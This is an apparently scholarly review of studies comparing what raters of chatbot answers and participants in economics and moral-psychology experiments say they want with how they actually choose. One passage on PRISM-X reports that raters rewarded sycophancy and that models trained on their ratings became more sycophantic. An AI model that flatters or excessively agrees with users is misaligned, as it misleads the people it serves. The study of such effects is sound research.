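To find out whether people reward what they say matters, Chen and colleagues let the weight on each feature vary with what the participant had said about the matching attribute:

participant's weight = average weight + γ × stated priority

The stated priority is how far the participant rated that attribute above or below their own average for the seven, in standard deviations of their own ratings. Someone whose sliders matched the sample averages would have rated helpfulness about one standard deviation above their own average and rated fit with their values about two below. If γ is 1, a participant whose priority is one standard deviation higher gives the feature one extra rating point per standard deviation. If γ is 0, the survey answer does not help predict how the person weighs the feature.

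γ averaged 0.09 across the seven attributes, with a standard error of 0.08, which is compatible with zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from -0.08 to 0.25, so any average effect on these measures is very small. Helpfulness was the main exception. Participants who rated it higher on the original 0–100 scale gave more weight to relevance, and this result remained statistically significant after correction for testing seven attributes.

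The text measures are crude, so the 0.09 may not mean that raters have poor self-insight. For "factual and informative", Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, which doesn't measure accuracy. Participants had also rated how well their favourite answer performed on each attribute, and these ratings had almost no association with several of the text measures. The standardised association was 0.01 between this count and how factual the answer seemed, and -0.01 between cautionary phrases and how safe it seemed. Length was more strongly associated with how factual an answer seemed, at 0.09.

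The hypothetical rater who wants complete answers and picks long ones may therefore be consistent, since long answers may seem complete. The rater might still be wrong about particular answers, because a long answer can leave out the main point.

Chen and colleagues then measured each attribute in two other ways. The first was a weighted combination of all 12 text features, with weights chosen to predict how participants perceived the attribute. For the second, without using the text, they took half of the participants, averaged their perceptions of each of the 21 models on each attribute, and used these averages as the models' profiles when analysing the other half's ratings, so no participant's own perceptions contributed to the profiles used to analyse their ratings. The table gives the average γ for each measure.

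| How the attribute is measured | γ, each measure on its own | γ, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Text measure designed for it | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Combination of text features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The 0.85 (standard error 0.23) means that people who gave an attribute relatively high priority also gave relatively high ratings to models that strangers had found strong on it. The comparable figure is the 0.00 from the same calculation, not the 0.09 from the earlier test. When the researchers resampled participants and rebuilt the profiles each time, the 95% interval for the difference between profiles and text measures ran from 0.16 to 1.12, so its size is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear.

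Part of this could be a preference for generally better models. The seven profiles are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. Chen and colleagues tested this by pairing each priority with the profile for a different attribute, such as safety with creativity. The average γ fell from 0.93 for the correct pairs to -0.06. When they removed the quality common to all seven profiles, γ was 0.29 and still statistically significant. Participants' survey answers therefore carried some information about the particular attributes they named.

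Raters' survey answers had little to do with counts of words and phrases, but they matched ratings when the measure was closer to what the question had asked about. This weakens the simple claim that raters don't know what they want, because changing the measure wouldn't have made a connection appear if their answers were unrelated to what they reward.

This result is still limited evidence of self-insight. The profiles describe models, so it doesn't show that people who value factuality recognise it in a particular answer. Averages over many raters are also less noisy than text measures, which could explain some of the advantage. The match was also uneven. In the joint calculation, γ was 1.50 for helpfulness and 1.43 for fluency, but only 0.17 for fit with the participant's values, which is indistinguishable from zero. The low figure for values may again reflect a measurement problem, because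 one person's feeling that a model reflects their values is weak evidence of whether it reflects anyone else's.

### Raters who asked for shorter answers

Length can be measured without a stand-in, by counting words. PRISM's survey had no slider for length, but participants wrote open comments after each conversation, and some complained that answers were too long or too short. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find these complaints, and detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%.

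For each rated conversation, the researchers took the share of the participant's other conversations that included a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share that included a request for longer ones. On average, participants gave an answer 5.56 more rating points for each standard deviation of length. Those one standard deviation higher on the request score gave 0.78 fewer points, a reduction of about a seventh, while those who asked for longer answers gave length more weight. The reduction was similar, at 0.68 points, when the researchers counted only requests made before the rated conversation, so participants weren't simply writing comments to fit ratings they had already given.

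The true relationship could be stronger or weaker. An independent coder found that about three quarters of the requests flagged by the rules were real, but that the rules had missed around four in five of the requests in the comments. Requests also had no detectable link with the weight on length in the same conversation. Perhaps people ask for shorter answers when they have just seen several long ones, whether or not they liked those answers.

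Even so, some participants clearly knew something about their own taste for length. The relative priorities they set on the sliders, though, added no detectable information about it. A developer who wants to know how long a rater likes responses to be would probably learn more by asking about length than by asking how important helpfulness is.

People may also think of different things when asked a general question than when judging a particular answer. Bell and colleagues searched the wishes people wrote in the PRISM survey and the reasons HelpSteer2 raters gave for particular choices. Words related to tone appeared in 25.5% of the wishes and 3.6% of the reasons, and words related to fairness in 11.5% and 0.7%. Words related to directness were more common in the reasons (14.2%) than in the wishes (8.3%). The two datasets involve different people and tasks, so the comparison can't show that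 anyone's choices contradicted their wishes. Few exchanges with a chatbot raise a question of fairness, so even people who care about it would seldom have reason to mention it when explaining a choice.

The reasons PRISM participants gave for their choices also tracked how they rated the answers. Citing an attribute as a reason had a standardised association of 0.55 with rating the answer highly on that attribute. The association with the answer's extra length was much weaker, at 0.045 before the researchers accounted for perceptions and 0.026 afterwards. Participants may have accurately reported the impressions that led to their choices. But they gave their reasons and performance ratings together, after the conversation, so they could have adjusted both to justify a choice they had already made. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain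 their judgements with plausible theories because they have little access to the real causes.

### Six conversations per rater

Some of the mismatch between what raters say and how they rate may arise because their preferences depend on the request. In PRISM, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it also rose with the length of the participant's prompt. The penalty for refusal language was smaller on controversial topics. "I like concise answers" could therefore be a fair summary of someone's general taste but a wrong description of what they prefer when they ask about abortion.

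Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight a rater gives to length varies about as much between that rater's own conversations as it does between raters. The average weight was 0.23, and the standard deviation was 0.17 for both kinds of variation. If the stable differences between raters follow a bell curve, as the researchers' model assumes, roughly one rater in eleven prefers shorter answers when everything else is equal. Like the raters who preferred paragraphs to lists, these raters could correctly say that the pooled rule doesn't describe them.

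Finding out who belongs to that group is much harder. When the researchers randomly split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated the feature weights from each, the two sets of weights had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with a median of six conversations, even if stable differences exist. If a developer inferred a personal rule from each participant's ratings and showed it to them, the rule would be mostly noise, and we would learn very little about their self-insight if they rejected it.

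Personal information did little to help predict choices. A formula that treated everyone alike correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of answers it hadn't seen. Letting the weights on text features vary with participants' sliders lowered this by 0.23 percentage points. Adding their comments on length and formatting raised it by 0.13 points, or about one more pair in 770. Using a more flexible formula, still the same for everyone, raised it by 1.11 points.

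### Sixty readers of short extracts

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 readers about their habits and the qualities they valued, such as a gripping plot or rich language. Each reader then chose the extract they preferred from each of 100 pairs, with extracts of about 150 words. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with about 76% accuracy. Methods that used the readers' survey answers reached at most 62%.

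The 76% is probably too high, which weakens the evidence that watching people works better than asking them. Chung and colleagues checked the model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best score on the test pairs. With only ten test pairs at a time, a program making new random guesses at each check would have a best score of about 74% on average. The rounds weren't independent, so the real inflation must be smaller, but the study doesn't show by how much. Logistic regression, a simpler method whose score wasn't selected this way, reached about 62% from each reader's own choices, no better than the best survey-based method.

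The survey's 62% is also hard to interpret, because the method that produced it learned the readers' shared tastes as well as what their answers added. The comparison therefore can't establish that readers' choices contain much more information than their statements. Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have left out relevant questions, that 60 readers may be too few, or that the stated preferences may be unhelpful or contradict the choices. The extracts were also only 150 words long, so a reader who wanted a gripping plot couldn't easily act on that wish when choosing between them.

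The survey didn't cover whether extracts were written by a person or a language model, but the readers' choices showed a strong pattern. In pairs with one of each, only six of the 60 readers picked the human text more often. Many of the others might be unhappy to read "prefers machine-written prose" in a summary of their taste, but they might still stand by every choice, since the extracts were short and a dull passage from a good novel could easily lose.

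### PRISM participants two years later

The 2023 survey answers might also have been passing opinions. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* by bringing back 530 PRISM participants in September 2025. They showed each participant the description of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier and asked whether it still reflected their preferences. Of the participants, 92% agreed or strongly agreed, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Just under half edited their text, mostly lightly. This suggests the answers were more than passing opinions, though people may be reluctant to disown their own words.

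Participants then wrote a prompt and chose among answers from four unnamed models. One was a standard open model. Another was trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a third was also trained on the individual participant's ratings. The fourth used a written description of the participant.

| Model | Chosen first |
|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, adapted to the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
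| Standard model | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit of training on ratings came from the pooled data, and the individual's own ratings added little, which fits the small gains from personal information in the earlier analysis. The last row isn't a fair test of whether people want what they ask for, because some of the descriptions contained only demographic details, such as age and employment status, and the rest mixed the participant's written wishes with their past ratings. These models also gave the shortest answers, and Kirk and colleagues found that the shortfall in choices and rankings was no longer significant after adjusting for length.

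Raters here also tended to choose longer answers. Each extra 100 characters in the first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen, enough to raise an even chance to about 61%. A language model also scored the conversations for several traits on a ten-point scale. At equal length, each extra point for specific, tailored content was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher out of 100, and each extra point for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) with a rating 2.25 points higher. The models trained on PRISM ratings were both more specific and more sycophantic than the others.

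Most people would probably endorse "prefer specific answers" and reject "prefer answers that flatter you". But the wording matters, as it does with "overly lengthy", and the same people might accept "prefer answers that take my side when I've explained my reasons".

The study also asked participants how acceptable they found different ways of personalising an AI. Methods that rely on their explicit judgements or stated wishes averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that draw conclusions from sources such as their chat history or psychological profile. Participants were thus fairly comfortable with a model learning from their ratings, but they hadn't seen what it had learned. Kirk and colleagues asked them to confirm their written wishes but never asked them about the pattern in their ratings. Nor did the PRISM survey or LiteraryTaste show anyone a rule inferred from their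 choices. A mismatch in these studies is a difference between two things a person did, neither of which the person has rejected.

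## Economics experiments in which people break a rule they chose

Economists have run experiments that include the step missing from these surveys. People first say which rules they want their choices to follow. They then make choices, see where those choices break the rules, and decide whether to change a choice, drop a rule or leave the conflict unresolved. The rules are choice axioms, which are general consistency requirements such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C". The choices are between lotteries, which offer stated chances of winning sums of money.

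The experiments grew out of an episode in 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some lotteries. Savage had based a theory of rational choice on a few axioms, and his choices broke one of them. He thought again and changed his mind. "I have corrected an error," he wrote in 1954 (quoted in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022). Allais thought that choices like Savage's first ones were reasonable and that the axiom was wrong.

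### One conflict, worked through

Nielsen and Rehbeck put two choices of this kind to their participants, at separate points in a long list:

- A: $10 for certain, or B: an 80% chance of $13.50 and otherwise nothing.
- C: a 25% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing, or D: a 20% chance of $13.50 and otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer A because it is certain, and D because 20% and 25% feel much the same while $13.50 is clearly more than $10. This pair of preferences breaks the independence axiom. Under that axiom, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

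The mixture can be pictured as a spinner that pays nothing on three quarters of the wheel. If the pointer lands on the remaining quarter, you receive A or B, whichever you picked beforehand. Picking A gives you a 25% chance of $10, which is C. Picking B gives you a 20% chance of $13.50 (a quarter of 80%), which is D. Your pick matters only if the pointer lands on that quarter, and in that case the choice is the same as the first one, between A and B.

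The algebra is short. Let u be the value a person places on a sum of money, with u(0) = 0, and suppose the person weights values by their chances. Choosing A over B means that

u(10) > 0.80 × u(13.50)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u(10) > 0.20 × u(13.50)

which means choosing C over D. No set of values can make A and D the best choices together.

There is also a case for choosing A and D. Someone who takes B and wins nothing has given up a sure $10 and may feel foolish, whereas someone who takes D and wins nothing would probably have won nothing with C either. The person may have cared about certainty, which the spinner removes. Anyone who picked A and D after accepting independence can restore consistency by switching from A to B or from D to C, give up the axiom, or live with the conflict.

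### Arguments given after the choice

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether people would follow Savage's sure-thing principle once they understood it. The principle, a close relative of independence, holds that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them. Participants made choices like Allais's, read arguments for and against what they had chosen, and then chose again. Few people changed their choices after reading why those choices broke the principle. The study had only 29 participants and no money at stake, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, so on its own it is weak evidence for Allais's view.

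Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the test with more people and real payments. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) summarise the result as confirming that people keep breaking the axiom after reading Savage's case for it. According to the 2024 version of Herweg and colleagues' paper, people's first choices did not break the axiom in a systematic direction, but their choices after reading the arguments did.

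Everyone read a challenge to their own choices, so people who had obeyed the axiom read a case for breaking it. The arguments may have moved people in both directions, so a steady total doesn't show that each person kept their original choice. A developer who explained to raters why they should accept or reject an inferred rule would have the same problem, because the raters' answers would partly reflect the explanation.

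### Choosing the rule before seeing the lotteries

Nielsen and Rehbeck reversed the order and started with the rules. They showed 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, 18 rules drawn as patterns of coloured circles. Each circle could stand for any lottery with prizes between $0 and $30. For each rule, participants decided whether to have a computer apply it for them or to make the choice themselves.

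One randomly drawn decision from the session determined each person's pay. If that decision was to select a rule, the computer applied the rule to a new set of lotteries and paid the person based on the result. So people had a reason to reject a rule if they thought it would sometimes give them the worse lottery. The researchers regard this as a demanding test, since people generally dislike having choices made for them.

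Of the 18 rules, six were real axioms and six were "control" axioms, each the opposite of a real one. The control for transitivity was "if you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer C to A". People who agree with whatever an experimenter shows them, or who would rather not make decisions, should select the controls as well as the real axioms. The last six rules were meaningless and were there to disguise the pairing.

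Participants then made 33 lottery choices, which the researchers had adapted from earlier studies because people often broke the axioms on them. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices, one at a time, with an explanation of what the rule would have picked. They could revise the rule, the choices, both or neither, and revised decisions could also determine their pay.

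About 85% of participants selected each real axiom, compared with 11% for each control. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60% selected all six real axioms and 64.5% selected no controls. The table's last three columns show what happened when participants' choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected.

| Axiom | Selected it | Of these, broke it at least once | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
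|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chances of reaching any given sum | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Consistency: choose the same way when a pair comes up again | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: the favourite of three stays the favourite when another option is gone | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
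| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that both lotteries share leaves the choice the same | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

Across all 468 conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% and dropped the axiom in 13%. They left 37% unresolved, and in the remaining 3% they either changed something without restoring consistency or both changed their choices and dropped the axiom. In the 124 conflicts with controls, by contrast, people dropped the control more often (35%) than they changed their choices to fit it (20%).

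Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. This is the best evidence in the economics literature that a person can sincerely want a rule, break it and afterwards favor the rule over their own choice. But participants who had selected a rule didn't follow it more often. They broke it in 30% of the tests, compared with 24% for those who had not selected it, a difference small enough to be chance. If raters behave similarly, a developer can't learn which rules they endorse by watching which ones they follow.

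Some people also valued the chance to revise. In a separate task, Nielsen and Rehbeck offered participants $1 to have their original choices count instead of their revised ones, and 46% refused for at least one axiom.

The worked example gave Savage less support. Of the participants who had selected the independence axiom, 37 broke it on the two pairs above. Eleven changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom, four gave up the axiom, and 21 kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it. The remaining participant changed choices but still broke the axiom.

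### What an unresolved conflict means

Those 21 people kept the axiom as well as the choices that broke it, so they don't clearly count as followers of Allais who stood by their choices on reflection. They had several possible reasons to leave the conflict unresolved, including tiredness. When the researchers charged a second group $1 for each choice they insisted on making themselves, people selected more rules and so faced more conflicts. This group left 33% of them unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 65% at the last.

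Another is that they may not have seen the problem. This is clearest with dominance. One question offered these lotteries:

- A: 10% chance of $2, 5% chance of $16, 85% chance of $19.
- B: 5% chance of $2, 5% chance of $3, 90% chance of $19.

B is the better lottery by any ordinary standard. It has a higher chance of paying at least $3 (95% against 90%), the same chance of paying at least $16 (90%) and a higher chance of paying $19 (90% against 85%). Yet 55 people who had selected the dominance axiom chose A. Herweg and colleagues suggest that people compare such lotteries line by line, and the middle line, $16 against $3, makes A look attractive. After the explanation, 18 of the 55 changed their choices, 12 dropped the axiom and 25 left the conflict unresolved. Few people who understood the arithmetic would defend A, so those 25 probably hadn't understood it.

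Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the laboratory data, giving each participant equal weight, because the original analysis had counted a person with ten conflicts ten times. All six axioms were still far more popular than their opposites. But the main result, that people change their choices to fit a real axiom more readily than to fit its opposite, held up clearly for only two axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Bayle and colleagues think the axioms may differ because some are harder to think about. Independence, branch independence and dominance are harder in the form Nielsen and Rehbeck gave them because they all involve mixtures of lotteries.

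Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people who break independence are rejecting it as a standard. This is in tension with their other explanation, since someone who can't see that a choice breaks a rule hasn't decided against the rule. Their negative finding on consistency is even weaker. Participants changed their choices in 79% of the conflicts over the consistency axiom, the highest rate, but so few had selected its opposite that only seven conflicts over the opposite were available for comparison.

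### Agreement with a rule and its opposite

Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version online with 500 people, focusing on the independence axiom and its opposite. 75% selected independence and 25% selected its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with independence, they changed them to fit in 31% of cases, and the rate was the same for the opposite rule. So these participants may have been deferring to whatever rule was on the screen, and their revisions are poor evidence that they respected independence in particular.

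The same participants took a cognitive reflection test, which consists of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Among participants whose choices conflicted with the independence axiom, 36% of those with below-average scores changed their choices and 17% dropped the axiom. Of those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. This fits poorly with the view that careful thought leads people to agree with Savage, although the result is only a correlation. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". A rule may help someone that undecided by breaking the tie, but that doesn't mean the original choice was an error.

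In March 2025, Bayle and colleagues ran their own online test of irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. The main result held on a smaller scale. People who had broken the axiom changed their choices to correct 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% of violations of the opposite rule. However, 78% had selected the axiom and 51% had selected its opposite, so at least 29% must have selected both. They can't all have understood the two rules and wanted both to govern their choices.

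### A German experiment with the opposite result

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original design had made the axioms look too good, because a sensible rule is easy to pick out next to an absurd one. In their experiment at the University of Bonn, they therefore left out the absurd control rules and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. They also let participants revisit all of their decisions, including those that fitted the axioms, and showed all the choices relevant to an axiom together.

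Support for the axioms was lower and more varied. Of the 237 people in the main experiment, 83% selected dominance, 68% transitivity, 54% consistency and 40% branch independence. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up wanting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up not wanting it and still breaking it. Of the 240 violations that fit either description, 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

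The 70% depends on whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck had studied only people who selected an axiom and then broke it. Herweg and colleagues also included people who had never wanted the axiom, reasoning that they are the most likely to break it on purpose. Only people who selected an axiom at the start can have broken a rule they chose. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data to those people, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, for example from 73% to 43% for transitivity.

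"Intentional" may also be too strong a word. In about 118 of the 167 intentional cases, the person declined the axiom at the start and never adopted it. Someone who clicked through the final stage without changing anything would leave the same record. Declining an axiom also doesn't have to mean rejecting it because, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, people who agree with a rule and expect to follow it anyway have no strict reason to let the rule choose for them. In the other 49 cases, people selected the axiom and gave it up after seeing their choices, which is much better evidence of a considered rejection.

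A closer comparison still favours the German result. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same lotteries in the visual format that Nielsen and Rehbeck used, and their 2024 version applies the American counting method to this group. The figures cover the four axioms that both studies tested.

| Conflicts between a selected axiom and a choice | Nielsen and Rehbeck (309) | Herweg and colleagues (95) |
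|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit | 44% | 11% |
| Dropped the axiom | 14% | 36% |
| Left the conflict | 38% | 52% |

### How the presentation may have produced the disagreement

Part of the gap probably comes from the lotteries. The contrast is clearest for transitivity, where people in the American study changed their choices in 66% of conflicts and people in the German comparison group never did. But the two groups had broken transitivity in quite different ways.

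In the American study, 32 of the 41 conflicts came from a list on which participants chose between one gamble and a series of sure sums, rising from $14 to $16.50. A participant broke transitivity by, for instance, choosing the gamble over $15 but $14.50 over the gamble, which implies a preference for $14.50 over $15. Hardly anyone would defend that preference, so naturally people who saw the conflict on a screen corrected it.

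With the German lotteries, people could choose in a circle and still have a reason for each choice. One set consisted of Bold (a 40% chance of €24, otherwise €5), Medium (a 70% chance of €14, otherwise €3) and Safe (€9 for certain). Someone who hates to miss out might choose Medium over Bold, to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. They might then choose Safe over Medium, to avoid being left with €3, and Bold over Safe, to avoid getting €9 when they could have had €24. Herweg and colleagues had picked their lotteries with this kind of regret in mind, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's included several that lead people to make mistakes.

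How the axioms were presented may also matter. A rule shown with coloured circles gives people nothing to object to. The independence axiom seems like common sense until one of the options is a sure $10, and participants selected the axiom before they had seen such an option. According to Herweg and colleagues, Nielsen and Rehbeck's screens also described people's choices as inconsistent with the rule, which could sound like a correction. The German screens only reminded people what they had chosen and named the option the assistant would have picked.

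Early agreement to an abstract rule can't explain everything, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants later saw the rule beside the choices that broke it and could drop it without penalty, yet few did. Those who kept it may have felt committed by then, or reluctant to contradict themselves. The two studies differ in so many ways, including language and country, that nobody can say how much of the gap each difference explains. An experiment that changed only the label, or only the order, would help more than another full redesign.

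### Reconsidering choices without naming a rule

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell University students hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement, without asking them to approve a rule in advance. A student might choose between $72,000 a year for certain and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. The researchers call the first round of answers "untutored" choices. They presented many of the decisions more than once in different forms, for example as a two-stage gamble and then as a single gamble with the same overall chances.

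When a student answered two versions of a question differently, the researchers put both answers on one screen. The student said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both cases or differently, and could then change either answer, both or neither. Students saw only their own two answers and the suggestion that these might be related, and were never shown the axiom itself.

Of the 596 students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure. Between their first untutored choices and the end of the second session, their contradictions between versions fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and their violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The researchers also estimated that the variance of the random error in people's choices fell by 70%, with no clear change in how cautious people were on average.

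To check whether people change answers simply because someone asks, Benjamin and colleagues included pairs of answers that already matched. Students revised contradictory pairs 46.0% of the time and matching pairs 1.9% of the time. This rules out the possibility that students revised only because they were asked, but they may still have wanted to please the researchers. A student who guessed that the researchers wanted matching answers would also leave matching answers alone.

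The one axiom that failed provides better evidence against mere compliance. It requires people to make the same choice whether or not they can see how they got there. In one version, the student saw a choice on its own. In the other, the student also saw the rest of the decision tree in grey, including the better and worse positions they could have been in. Contradictions between these versions did not decline at all with reconsideration. The students had the same opportunity to make these answers consistent, so they may care about what might have been. The method can thus separate choices people disown from choices they stand by, at least for students patient enough to spend an hour on each round.

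### From lotteries to answers

The rules in all these experiments came from theorists. An axiom restricts how a person's choices fit together but not what the person should want. For example, cautious and reckless people can both obey the independence axiom. A rule like "Prefer the longer answer" specifies what a rater should want, and a rater can reject it and still choose coherently. The 85% support for axioms therefore doesn't show how many raters would accept a rule that software had inferred from their labels.

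Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants broke a rule they had accepted, but people can also follow a rule they would not accept. The invented rater who picked the longer answer in 30 of 40 pairs made choices that mostly fit a rule, but might reject that rule on seeing it. In the German data, across the four axioms, people who had declined an axiom still obeyed it throughout the relevant tests about 61% of the time. Software that read only their choices could not have distinguished them from people who wanted to follow the axiom.

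Exceptions would also need different treatment. Nielsen and Rehbeck told participants to select a rule only if it would always suit them, and a single pair of choices can break a rule such as independence. An inferred rule that predicts 75% of a rater's picks already has exceptions. When the researchers charged participants $1 to make their own choice, people selected more rules, presumably because they would now accept a rule that was mostly right. A rater who is told "you prefer longer answers" needs to know whether the developer means always or usually, since many people would accept "usually" but reject "always".

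The procedure would transfer well to raters. A developer could show them an inferred rule next to the picks that fit it and the picks that don't, and let them revise either side or neither. For rules about length, showing all the relevant picks together, as in Bonn, would work better than showing one pair at a time, because a single pair can't show a habit. Some raters should also see the opposite rule, "prefer the shorter answer", in the same format, because a rater who agrees to both rules gives the developer no information about length. At least 29% of the online participants accepted both a rule and its reverse, and many raters also work online.

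## Moral-judgement studies that compare choices with the principles people defend

Some moral psychologists have established which principle people's judgements follow, then asked the same people to explain those judgements. The economists instead started with a rule and looked for choices that broke it. The psychologists' method is closer to a developer's situation, because the rule comes from the choices and nobody has agreed to it beforehand.

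### Three principles and a runaway boxcar

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles:

- Action: harming someone by acting is worse than harming them by failing to act.
- Intention: harming someone as the means to a goal is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect.
- Contact: harming someone through physical contact is worse than harming them without it.

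They wrote 18 pairs of dilemmas, six for each principle, and the two dilemmas in a pair differed only in the factor under test. In one set, a railway boxcar is about to kill five people:

- Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into its path, which slows the boxcar and saves the five.
- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the footbridge, with the same result.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, and doesn't.
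- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track. The lever also drops a man in front of it there, although his death does nothing to save the five.

Evan's case differs from Jeff's in action, from Dennis's in intention, and from Frank's in physical contact. On a website, 332 people rated each case from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). They rated Evan's act 0.70 points less permissible than Jeff's omission and 0.50 points less permissible than Dennis's act. They rated Frank's push 1.07 points less permissible than Evan's use of a lever. Ratings differed in the predicted direction for all 18 pairs of cases, and the difference was statistically significant for 17. The researchers therefore knew that these factors affected people's judgements, which an ordinary set of comparison labels can't establish.

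Participants then saw up to five of the pairs side by side, with a reminder of which case they had judged more permissible, and had to justify the difference. The researchers asked only about pairs where the participant's ratings had followed the principle. They classified 526 justifications, each of which could fall into several categories.

| The justification contained | Action | Intention | Contact |
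|---|---|---|---|
| a difference that accounts for the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| a difference that doesn't account for them | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| doubt about how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| a denial that the cases differ morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| a claim to have made a slip, or facts missing from the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

Most people could explain why they had judged Evan more harshly than Jeff. But fewer than a third of the justifications for the intention pairs adequately explained the judgements, even though the people writing them had just followed the intention principle. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) studied this principle alone in a large online sample and also found a mismatch between people's judgements and their justifications.

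The contact results are the most relevant to inferred rules. People could usually say that the two cases differed in whether the victim was touched, but Cushman and colleagues describe them as "relatively unwilling to endorse" that distinction. One participant noticed the pattern in their own judgements, worked out the rule behind it and then rejected it, feeling "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing" and finding that view "hard to justify now".

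The table doesn't show how common that reaction was. Only 13% of the contact justifications denied a moral difference. Another 32% claimed a mistake or added facts to the story, but those two responses mean different things, and some of the mistakes may have been real. In one contact pair, the average difference in ratings was only 0.10 points, so many people who rated contact as worse there may have done so by accident. However, the three principles still differed on every measure after the researchers adjusted for the size of the rating gaps.

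### Failing to state a rule and rejecting it

Many participants who couldn't state the intention principle might have accepted it if they had seen it written down. Similarly, native English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball". They may be unable to state the rule about adjective order, but would probably agree with it if a linguist stated it. Philosophers call the intention principle the doctrine of double effect and have debated it at length, so people have little reason to be embarrassed about believing it.

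People can disown a rule only if they recognise it. The participant who felt fooled had recognised it, but someone who wrote that Evan and Dennis were morally the same may not have noticed that a death was a means in one case and a side effect in the other. The 17% who denied a difference in the intention pairs may therefore include people who had not rejected the rule.

If raters never mention a feature that drives their picks, the developer should show them the rule, since they might accept it even though they didn't mention it. If they recognise the rule and call it a bias, the developer has a reason to correct the labels. Cushman and colleagues didn't show people the three principles and ask whether each should govern their judgements. They note that their method is better at ruling out conscious use of a principle than at confirming it, because someone who states a principle may have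 worked it out only when asked.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from visitors to a website about self-driving cars. In each scenario, the car's brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses whether it stays on course or swerves. Each option kills a different group. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' age, sex, fitness and social status.

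For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared one group than the other:

difference = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old)

For age, the difference was 0.49. One of the two groups always survived, so visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. They also tended to spare women over men, athletes over large people and executives over homeless people, effects the researchers call weaker but clear. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, or about 53% to 47%.

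A program trained to reproduce these choices would learn to weigh people's lives by age, sex and status. German guidelines from 2017 prohibit such distinctions based on personal features. Awad and colleagues didn't recommend that cars discriminate. They wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but warned of a backlash if a car sacrificed children.

### An option to treat people equally

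The visitors had no way to say that a car should ignore someone's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected people's answers. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how companies should program self-driving cars, with one question for each feature. A random half had to choose which group to save, while the others could also choose to treat the two groups equally.

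Of those who had to choose, 87.7% saved women over men. Of those who had the third option, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. Nobody answered in both formats, but random assignment makes the two halves comparable, and both percentages are so high that at least 85% of people would presumably have given both answers. The two answers are consistent, because someone may think that cars should ignore sex and still have a view about whom to save if ignoring it is impossible.

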